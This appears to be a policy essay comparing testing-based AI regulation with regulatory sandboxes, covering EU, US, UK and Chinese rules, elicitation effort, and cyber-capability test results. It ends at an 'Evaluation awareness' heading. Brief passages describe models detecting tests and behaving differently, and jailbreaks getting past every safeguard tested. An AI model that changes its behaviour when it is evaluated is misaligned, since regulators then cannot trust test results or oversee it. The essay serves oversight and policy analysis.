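# Testing or sandboxes: two approaches to AI regulation and how regulators choose between them

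## What the two approaches are

Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) often have to make decisions about a product when nobody, including its developer, can predict with confidence how it will behave in use. They have two main ways to find out more before the product spreads. In testing-based regulation, the regulator requires tests and makes release, or the conditions of release, depend on the results. In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator lets the firm try the product on a small scale, for a limited time, under supervision.

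*Regulatory sandbox* (2015), a report by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, gives the example of a firm that wants to sell automated investment advice. The firm opens its platform to a limited number of real customers, and human advisers check each piece of advice after the software issues it but before any money moves. The firm learns how customers use the platform and how the algorithm's advice compares with a human's. A regulator who preferred tests would instead have the firm run the algorithm on, say, ten thousand invented client files and report the error rate before any customer used the platform. The test can cover unusual cases that a few hundred customers would never bring, but only the sandbox trial can show whether customers misunderstand the platform's questions.

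### Testing-based regulation

Testing-based, or evaluation-heavy, regulation makes a firm's duties or its permission to release a system depend mainly on the results of evaluations. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what it does when someone attacks its safeguards. The firm has to run the tests or let others run them, and document the results. The testers may be the developer's own staff, hired outsiders or a government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which was called CAISI until 2026.

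Many such rules use a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model must have added safeguards or may not be released. The regulator therefore learns mostly about a model's ability under test conditions. How much the tests reveal depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do through prompts, tools and extra training. Results are also less reliable if the model shows evaluation awareness, meaning that it detects it is being tested, because it may then behave differently.

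The public gets access to the system only after the tests. Very large numbers of people may then start using it at once, unless the developer chooses a staged release, giving it to a few users first and to more as evidence comes in.

### The regulatory sandbox

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a regulatory sandbox as a controlled framework, set up by an authority, in which a firm can develop, train and test an innovative AI system for a limited time under supervision. The firm and the authority first agree on a written plan. At the end, the authority writes an exit report that records what the firm did and the results.

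Some sandboxes add legal relief, such as a waiver, an exemption or a promise not to fine. Under the options listed in the FCA's report, a new firm could get a restricted licence that covered only the trial. An established firm could get a letter promising no enforcement action over the trial, or a waiver of particular rules, though the FCA could not waive rules that came from EU law. Under *Chapter VI* of the EU AI Act, participants who keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith escape administrative fines but remain liable for any damage to third parties. This is less relief than the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, describes when it says firms in EU sandboxes are free to ignore or modify a rule for the period. According to the IAPP, Singapore has run AI sandboxes with no evident relief, since it has no comparable AI law to relax, and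 attracts firms with grants and access to AI systems.

The regulator learns from a sandbox how a product works with real people in a real market and whether the existing rules make sense for it. Some members of the public encounter the product during the trial. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* describes the tests as taking place in a live market. In the EU, the trial comes before the product goes on sale. People may still encounter it then, because the trial can include testing in real-world conditions, which the Act does not count as placing the product on the market.

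Small trials often miss rare harms. Suppose a product seriously harms one customer in a thousand, independently of the others. The chance that a trial with 500 customers would include no such harm is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%. The firm would then probably leave the sandbox with a clean record, and if it later served a million customers, it would seriously harm about a thousand of them.

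### The other thing with the same name

Software engineers also use the word "sandbox" for an isolated computer environment where a program can run without affecting outside systems. Calling this an isolated test environment and keeping "sandbox" for the legal arrangement avoids confusion, but many people don't make this distinction. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) note in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* that a growing number of European projects are called "AI sandboxes". They distinguish technical sandboxes, which offer tools for experiment and assessment outside the formal legal framework, from regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm works directly with the authority on what the law requires.

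Confusing the two meanings of "sandbox" leads to mistakes in both directions. Someone who hears that a model "ran in a sandbox" may assume that a regulator was watching, when the developer may have run it on a sealed-off server with no supervision and no legal consequences. The opposite mistake seems worse. Someone who hears that a regulator has admitted a risky product to a sandbox may assume that the product is sealed off, when the purpose may be to try it on customers. Those customers are protected by a cap on the scale of the trial, informed consent, compensation for losses, and the regulator's right to stop the trial. These protections work fairly well when the worst outcome is a bad investment, but they do not contain the product. Arguments that regulatory sandboxes are a safe place for dangerous AI usually rely on the engineers' meaning of the word.

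In 2015 the FCA described an approach between the two, a "virtual sandbox" in which firms would try products on public or shared data without entering the real market. It saw no risk to customers in this approach, but expected to see less of what firms did.

### Where they come from

The FCA's innovation programme dates from October 2014. The Treasury then asked it to look into a sandbox for financial services, and the FCA announced the plan in a report in November 2015. The plan responded to complaints that uncertainty about the rules delays new products and deters investors. The FCA put the added delay at about a third of the time to market and the loss in company valuations at about 15%, but it took those figures from studies of medical technology and drug development, so for finance they were guesses by analogy. The sandbox opened in May 2016, and Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA's regulatory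 sandbox opens to applications* (2016) reported that firms had until 8 July to apply for the first group. Some accounts therefore date the first sandbox to 2015 and others to 2016. Buscemi and colleagues count over 70 jurisdictions with regulatory sandboxes by the early 2020s, mostly for financial products.

Testing products before sale is much older than AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the case for applying it to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The paper used the term for highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. Laws now identify frontier models by the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue or the model's capability.

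Their argument starts from the premise that a developer may not know what it has built. A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Their examples are arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though they acknowledge that other researchers dispute the pattern. After release, users keep finding ways round the safeguards, and they also find new abilities by giving the model tools or training it further. Release is also hard to reverse. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers have the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that make up a trained model), and within a week users had posted them on several websites. If a dangerous ability comes to light only after that point, nobody can take the model back, so someone has to examine it before release.

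They derive several standards from this: risk assessment before deployment, scrutiny by outside experts, a release decision based on the results, and monitoring after release. The strictest version is a government licence to deploy, as in drug regulation, where a company may sell a drug only after proper testing. They also consider a licence to develop, because thieves can steal a model before its release.

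Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities and was probably excessive for the models of 2023. They conceded that no robust and comprehensive set of evaluations existed. The lead authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which could bear the cost of a licence more easily than smaller rivals could, and they warned that regulation can entrench incumbents. They also gave a good reason not to rely on tests alone. They wrote that nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything, and that releasing models step by step to groups of users had been a key way of finding out what the models could do. That is close to the reasoning behind a sandbox. Supporters of the two approaches disagree about whether the first mistake in real use will be small enough to learn from.

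### Systems and models in the EU AI Act

EU legislators adopted both approaches in the AI Act but applied them to different things. The Act distinguishes AI systems from general-purpose AI models. An AI system is roughly a finished, machine-based product that turns inputs into predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and firms can build it into many products. In *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the European Commission describes such models as the foundation for many AI systems. A program that uses a large language model to rank job applicants is a system built on a model.

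The ranking program is also a high-risk AI system, the Act's term for an AI product in a listed sensitive use, such as recruitment or medical devices. Its provider must show that it meets a list of requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. The EU postponed some of the high-risk duties in July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The developer of the underlying model must evaluate it under the EU AI Act's *Article 55* if it carries "systemic risk", which is roughly a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society that is specific to the most capable models. The evaluation includes deliberately attacking the model to find its weak points.

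Sandboxes fall under the rules for AI systems. Chapter VI opens them to any innovative AI system, high-risk or not, and member states must have at least one running by 2 August 2027. The maker of the ranking program can apply, but the chapter doesn't let the developer of the underlying language model replace its evaluation with a supervised trial.

The two approaches overlap for high-risk systems, which face both because conformity assessment is itself a kind of testing. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, increased the overlap. It lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, set up its own sandbox for, among others, systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Small and mid-sized firms have priority, but a frontier developer's chatbot could in principle enter such a sandbox, though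 the model inside the chatbot would still need its evaluation.

### Side by side

| | Testing-based regulation | Regulatory sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What can this system do, and how does it fail, under test conditions? | How does this product work with real users, and do the rules fit it? |
| Timing | Mainly before release, with repeats when new information comes in | During a limited trial, which may already involve some of the public |
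| Who takes part | Every developer the rule covers | Firms that apply and that the regulator accepts |
| Legal effect | Results trigger duties, safeguards or a bar on release | Guidance, an exit report and sometimes legal relief |
| Who bears the risk of error | The public at large if the tests miss a danger; the firm and its would-be customers if they raise a false alarm | Trial users first, then the firm, which usually stays liable; the wider public if the trial was too small |

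The columns describe two extremes, and most real schemes fall between them. A firm can test a product on stored data, then with invited volunteers, then with paying customers while a person checks every decision, and finally without those checks. At each step the evidence gets more realistic and a mistake does more harm.

Medicine shows how testing and sandboxes fit together. The FCA compared consenting sandbox customers to patients in a clinical trial, while Anderljung and colleagues compared a deployment licence to the approval of a drug. Trials and approval are stages of one process. Laboratory results determine whether a trial on people may start, the trial exposes a limited number of people to the drug under supervision, and its results go to the authority that decides whether the drug can be sold. The AI Act links the two approaches in a similar but more limited way. A firm may use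 its sandbox exit report as evidence in the conformity assessment, and the assessors must take the report positively into account.

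## How to run a testing-based regime

A regulator who sets up a testing regime must decide which models to cover, how testers will get access to them, which dangers to test for, how hard the testers should try, what result counts as too dangerous, what happens then, and when to test again. Early choices limit later ones. For example, testers who can only type questions into a chat window cannot find out what someone who stole the model's weights could do, wherever the regulator sets the threshold.

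Governments have settled these points very differently. EU law puts evaluation duties on developers, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. China requires a security assessment before a generative AI service opens to the public. The US federal government has a voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would make review compulsory. Laws in California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on developers' own safety plans.

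### Deciding which models to cover

The simplest line to draw is one in computing power. The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps a computer performs, as *GPAI models*, a summary of the Act's rules, notes. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore reach the line at about 17 trillion tokens:

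6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁵

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, so it knows its duties early and has little room to argue about them. But computing power is only a proxy for danger. If a better training method halves the computation needed for a given ability, an equally dangerous model can fall well below the threshold. The Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, and lets a developer argue that its model above the threshold carries no systemic risk. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher.

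Revenue is even easier to check. New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must register with the state by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers, a trade news site. A revenue threshold spares universities and start-ups the cost of compliance. But it also exempts small companies with dangerous models, and this problem grows as training gets cheaper.

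A regulator can also choose which models to cover by what they can do rather than by proxies. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, then decides which models are "covered frontier models". This tracks the danger more closely, but a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether the testing rules apply to it. Developers cannot compare their own results with a classified threshold, so the order lets them ask the government while a model is still in development.

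In China, whether an AI system must be assessed depends on the service it provides. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require an assessment of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. A small company's chatbot can fall under the rule while a much more capable model that a laboratory uses only internally does not. The rule makes sense if the concern is what the public will read, but it would be a poor one for a model that might help its developer's staff, or someone who steals it, to build a weapon.

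Combining two of these lines probably works better than using any one alone. Regulators could use computing power to decide which developers must run a short screening test, and the screening result to decide which models get a full evaluation. The screening test would have to be cheap, and its designers should prefer false alarms to misses.

The rules also need a compliance deadline for models already on the market. The EU gives developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

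### Getting access

Testers can have different levels of access to a model. Those who use an application programming interface (API), which lets software send the model questions and collect the answers, can run thousands of trials but see little more than a customer would. Those who have the model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing requests, or examine its internal state while it runs.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the terms for testing AI models in the EU. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for API access, source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It may also specify the speed and capacity of the connection. Otherwise,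 a developer could ruin a test of ten thousand runs by responding slowly. A developer that could read the test questions could also train its next model on them, so the Commission can make it switch off any logging of what the testers do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

These are reserve powers. The EU has no routine government test before release, so most models will reach its market on the basis of the developer's own evaluation. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases it must first consult the Board, on which the member states sit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office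 Actually Have?* adds that the AI Office may start with a "structured dialogue" about the developer's own tests and safeguards before it asks for access.

The main argument against deep access is that it makes the model's weights easier to steal. Every outside team that holds the weights is another place from which someone can take them, and thieves have the most to gain from the models that most need testing. The EU requires its appointed experts to follow security protocols throughout their work, and the US order makes government access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. Testers can also work on the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave.

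In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something close to this, suggesting that all frontier companies give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*). Anthropic planned to give its evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment. Evaluators who are in the building all year can notice a skipped test or an unreported result that a team given a finished model for 30 days will probably miss. However, they may also come to adopt the company's point of view.

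### Choosing the dangers

Limiting the list of dangers lets testers build good tests for each but leaves more gaps. The US framework has the shortest list, since its benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as an emerging means of attack. The NSA also already has experts in hacking. The American AI Security Act would add help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons to the list.

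The EU list is longer. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The article doesn't list specific tests, but the safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives more detail. The code is a voluntary document that developers can sign and follow to show that they comply. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. Signatories must also look for other risks specific to their own model. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Developers that don't sign must still meet the requirements of Article 55 and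 find their own way to show that they do.

China's assessment mainly covers the content a service generates. The national standard in force since November 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, lists risks such as content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and infringement of other people's rights. Much of this is political censorship, though the assessment process would work the same way for other content.

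Lists of dangers go out of date. In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, another federal bill. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If a statute lists the dangers itself, legislators will need to amend it whenever a new one like this appears. Letting an agency update the list avoids that wait but gives the agency more discretion.

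To test for a danger, someone first has to specify who would do the harm, what that person lacks, and which of the missing steps the model might supply. For hacking, testers can build a copy of a company's network in an isolated environment, tell the model to reach a particular file, and record how many steps it completes without help. For biological weapons, they cannot carry out the whole process, so they test parts of it, such as whether the model can correct a mistake in a harmless laboratory procedure that needs similar skills.

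### Setting the elicitation effort

The same model can look harmless or dangerous depending on how much work the testers put in. In the least thorough tests, they ask each question once, in plain words, without giving the model the tools or extra training that fuller elicitation involves.

The number of attempts changes a test's result a great deal. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a test server on each independent attempt. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. One laboratory could truthfully report a 5% success rate while another reported that the model almost always gets in. The 92% figure is the relevant one if an attacker can keep trying without being noticed. A rule that requires "testing for cyber capabilities" without fixing the number of attempts lets the developer choose which figure to report.

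A regulator can set the required testing effort in hours, money or attempts, which is easy to check but soon out of date. The Code of Practice instead requires signatories to match the elicitation that realistic misusers could manage, and to keep the risk of underestimating the model low. That standard will stay current for longer but is more open to dispute. Perhaps the rules should set a minimum budget and also require a report of exactly what the testers did, so that others can judge whether they tried hard enough.

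Testers should run the model both with and without its safeguards. The test with safeguards shows what a member of the public could get out of the model at release. The test without them shows what a thief, an insider, or a user who later finds a way around the filters could get. If a developer reports only the first result, the regulator cannot tell whether the model is incapable of harm or is only prevented from it by the safeguards.

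### Fixing the threshold

China's standard sets numerical thresholds. The provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 at random, and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the time when tested on a bank of at least 500 questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of at least 500 harmless questions. People must check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 96% of those must be acceptable.

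The limit on refusals is a good idea that regulators elsewhere could copy. Without it, a provider could pass by making the service refuse everything.

When a test uses a random sample of questions, a service that falls short of the standard can also pass by chance. If the pass mark is 90% and a service gives acceptable answers 89% of the time, it has about a 17% chance of scoring 900 or more on 1,000 random questions. If the provider can take the test five times with new questions each time, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 60%. The rules should therefore limit the number of attempts or require the provider to report all of them.

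A 90% pass mark allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable for rude or politically unwelcome text, where each bad answer does limited damage, but not for instructions on making a nerve agent, where one accurate answer is enough to do serious harm. Frontier developers therefore mostly use capability thresholds, which describe an ability in words, such as giving an untrained person substantial help in making a known biological weapon. Testers then have to decide which scores on which tests show that a model has the ability, and most of the disagreement is about that decision.

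Regulators should require added safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose experts think a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and that in the past better prompts and tools have added up to 15 percentage points within months of release. The added safeguards should then start at a score of 45%. Some models will get safeguards they didn't need, which costs money and annoys users.

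Regulators must also decide who sets the risk thresholds. The Code of Practice has each developer define its own tiers of risk and explain them to the AI Office, and SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds but requires them to publish them. Developers know the most about their models, but they can also set a threshold just above the model they are about to sell. The US order has the government set the threshold and keep it secret. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to the test and avoids publishing a list of dangerous tasks. But in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, while the agencies keep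 the final decision. These centres already work with secret material and don't depend on developers for money, so her proposal would add an outside check while keeping the benchmark classified.

### Attaching a consequence

The mildest consequence is publicity. Under the RAISE Act, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and issue transparency reports, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. So the law relies less on fines than on embarrassment and on what other regulators and courts do with the published material.

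Executive Order 14409 has no penalty, and it prohibits using its testing framework to create any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for new models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework by the August deadline. The government invites developers to take part. If a test shows that a model is very good at hacking, the developer learns this and can work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get early access to strengthen their defences. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that the order still creates classified benchmarks and a government review window before release. A later law could build on these and make them compulsory.

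The EU's powers go much further. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may request that a developer reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

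That process takes time, and the developer gets at least 21 days just to answer the preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures before formal proceedings begin. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding, meaning the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act. A dangerous test result alone might not be enough, since the Commission has to connect it to a duty the developer has failed to meet.

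Several American bills would make compliance a condition of release or go further. Under S.2938, a US Senate bill, nobody could deploy an advanced AI system without giving the government the information it requires, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, or about $55 million a day, the minimum fine would be less than 2% of revenue, so the ban itself would have to be the main deterrent. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development of AI, as well as its releases, if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

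A developer who will lose a product launch over a bad result has a strong reason not to try hard to bring out the model's full capabilities in testing. So the heavier the consequence, the less a regulator should rely on the developer's own tests. If the consequence is mild, the developer can more easily be honest, but may then do nothing about what it finds. Either way, the regulator should write the consequence down before the results come in, since a company with a finished model and a launch date will always have arguments for why a particular result doesn't count.

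### The American AI Security Act as a timetable

Under the American AI Security Act, whether a developer could release a model would depend partly on whether the government met a deadline. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model and could extend this by another 30. The developer could then generally release the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government didn't finish the review in time, the developer could release the model anyway.

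Suppose a developer hands over a model on 1 March 2027, and any change the NSA recommends takes three weeks to make.

| What the NSA does | Earliest release |
|---|---|
| Finishes on 31 March and recommends nothing | 31 March |
| Finishes on 31 March and recommends stronger safeguards | 21 April |
| Extends, finishes on 20 April and recommends stronger safeguards | 11 May |
| Extends and has not finished by 30 April | 30 April, with no changes |

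The last two rows show a flaw in the rule, which is most lenient towards the models that are hardest to evaluate. If the NSA finds a problem on day 50, the developer has to wait until 11 May. But if the model is too complicated for the NSA to reach a conclusion in 60 days, the developer can release it unchanged on 30 April. The rule also rewards developers for answering the NSA's questions slowly, unless the clock stops while the agency waits.

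Without the rule, though, an agency could block a model indefinitely by doing nothing, either because it lacked staff or because nobody wanted to sign the approval. A better compromise might be to pause the deadline when the developer causes the delay, and to allow only a staged release if the review is overdue, until it is complete.

Executive Order 14409 lets a developer decide whether to give the government early access to a model, and for how long, "up to 30 days". The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order counts the days back from the model's release to other trusted partners, although Taft describes the review as coming before public release. A developer planning to release a model to those partners on 31 March could give the government access on 1 March, on 25 March, or not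 at all, and could choose any later date for public release. If the developer gave access for the full period, the government would see the model earlier than a public-release rule would require, but it could not delay the release.

### Retesting after changes

Developers keep changing models after release. They train them further, connect them to new tools, loosen filters that annoyed customers, or let them work longer on each problem. Any of these changes can make an old test result useless, even if the weights stay the same.

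The simplest rule is to retest at a fixed interval, say every six months, which is easy to plan for but ignores what happened in between. The American AI Security Act would instead require a new review before deployment after a "substantial modification". If the threshold for "substantial" is low, the NSA will spend its time on weekly updates, but if it is high, a developer can avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones. For example, if the rules require a retest when a model's score rises five points over the previous version, a developer could ship ten updates of two points each without triggering one, and the model would end up 20 points above the version the government tested. Regulators can close this gap by comparing each update with the last version that had a full evaluation.

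Events outside the laboratory, above all serious incidents, should also be grounds for retesting. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and California within 15 days, and the EU AI Act requires reports without undue delay. These reports are useful for retesting only if someone at the receiving office has the authority to order a new test. Under the EU rules, the Commission can reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly, or if the Commission relied on incomplete or misleading information.

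### Who does the testing

Developers can test earliest and most cheaply because they have the weights, know how the model was trained, and can start during training. Article 55 and the state laws all rely on developers to test. The weakness is that the testers work for the company that wants to sell the model. The Code of Practice therefore also asks signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators unless, for instance, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

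Government testers have no product to sell and can use classified information about real attackers. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is probably right about the clearances when the tests cover weapons and hacking. Governments also struggle with capacity, because they have to compete with developers for the same few specialists.

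New York is trying a middle option between state and private testing. Its Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, will evaluate the safety and security of advanced AI systems and help the new state office that enforces the RAISE Act review companies' safety frameworks. The centre starts with $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers' account of the RAISE Act mentions no duty for developers to give the centre access to unreleased models, so the centre may depend on their cooperation or work with publicly available versions.

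Private auditors can grow with demand, but the companies they audit usually pay them and can switch to a more lenient firm. Regulators can limit this problem in several ways. Under the EU's implementing regulation, when the Commission appoints an independent expert, it must consider any ownership, management or staff the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This list of conflicts matters less than the fact that the Commission picks the expert, because an auditor tries to please whoever hires it. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new under secretary of commerce license the independent organisations that assess developers, so an auditor that passed every developer could lose its licence.

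California's legislators have worked on two other models. AB 1405, as Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in 2025, would create a public registry where AI auditors enrol and people can report auditors' misconduct. A registry is cheap and makes auditors easier to hold to account, but enrolling doesn't prove that an auditor is competent. SB 813, from State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have the state designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. In its early form, certification would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits over harm. Developers would then have a strong incentive to get certified, but an equally strong one to choose the most lenient certifier, so the state would have to watch the certifiers closely.

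### Testing a model and auditing a firm

Many of these laws use "audit" to mean a compliance audit, which checks whether the company followed its own safety plan. This is different from a model evaluation because the auditor reads records, interviews staff and checks dates, and may never run the model.

An audit and a test can disagree even when both are done correctly. Suppose a developer's plan promises that staff will ask each new model 200 questions about biological weapons, once each, and delay release if more than ten of the answers would be useful to an attacker. The staff do this, count six, and release the model. An auditor confirms every step and reports full compliance. Then an outside tester gives the same model a search tool and 50 attempts at each question, and gets useful answers to 40 of the questions. The results differ because the plan was too weak. Conversely, a company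 that skipped half its promised tests on a harmless model would fail the audit, although nobody was in danger.

The state laws are mostly about plans. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe this as trusting companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check the claims. They see the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for better rules later. That is a reasonable approach when nobody knows which tests to require, but until then the law is only as strict as the companies' plans. They also think California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

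Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds independent compliance audits, required annually from 2028. An annual audit is a good way to check whether a company keeps its promises, but it is poorly suited to stopping a dangerous release, since a company may release several models between audits. A legislature could also have the auditors rerun a random sample of the developer's tests with more attempts and better tools, and report whether the results would still have stayed within the plan's thresholds.

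## How far test results can be trusted

Government testers have already produced results that a regulator could act on, the most detailed of which concern hacking. AISI built a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Its older tests were mostly capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. These challenges test single skills, whereas a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps together.

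Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI) in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026. A month later AISI tested a newer version, which finished twice as often, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The token budget in the table is the amount of text a model could process in one attempt.

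| Model | Attempts | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 6 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 10, with up to 100 million tokens | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 10 each, with up to 100 million tokens | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 up to 10 million tokens, 5 up to 100 million | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex | 15 each up to 10 million tokens, 5 up to 100 million | 0 |
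| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o | 10 each, with up to 10 million tokens | 0 |

The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, completed 16. A regulator could use this result to decide whether a model should be released to everyone at once. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Anthropic initially gave Mythos only to a limited group of organisations, which used it to look for weaknesses in software, and released a public version with more safeguards in June.

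AISI has also measured how well safeguards hold up, in a December 2025 trends report described in Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI got around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time its staff needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules across the board, rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. A regulator who read this would treat safeguards as a way to slow down a determined attacker, and would ask what other protections exist.

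Ten attempts is a small sample, however. If a model finishes three of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, luck would put the newer one this far ahead nearly one time in five. Other evidence makes a real improvement more likely. The newer version also solved AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, and no model had solved it before. But a rule that triggered safeguards at a 50% success rate would have treated the two versions differently based on very weak evidence.

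### Weak elicitation

A success in a test is much better evidence of a model's abilities than a failure. If a model takes over a simulated network, it is capable of doing so, but if it fails, the testers may not have tried hard enough.

AISI's results depended on the effort put into testing. Models got further into the attack as their token budgets grew, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI expects that it would do better with more. A tester who had stopped at 10 million would have rated the same model as less dangerous. The zeros for Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o in the last row of the table are weaker evidence than those for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o had a tenth of the budget.

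Testers can respond by publishing the budget along with the score, as AISI does, and by showing how the score changes as the budget grows. If the curve levels off well before the budget limit, more effort of the same kind probably won't change the result much. If it is still rising at the limit, a regulator should read the score as a minimum. But the curve cannot show what a new tool or extra training would add.

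Some elicitation also needs access that a customer doesn't have. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, so that they can help developers find problems such as jailbreaks. If testers' access stays the same while models improve, they will therefore probably miss more each year.

### Evaluation awareness

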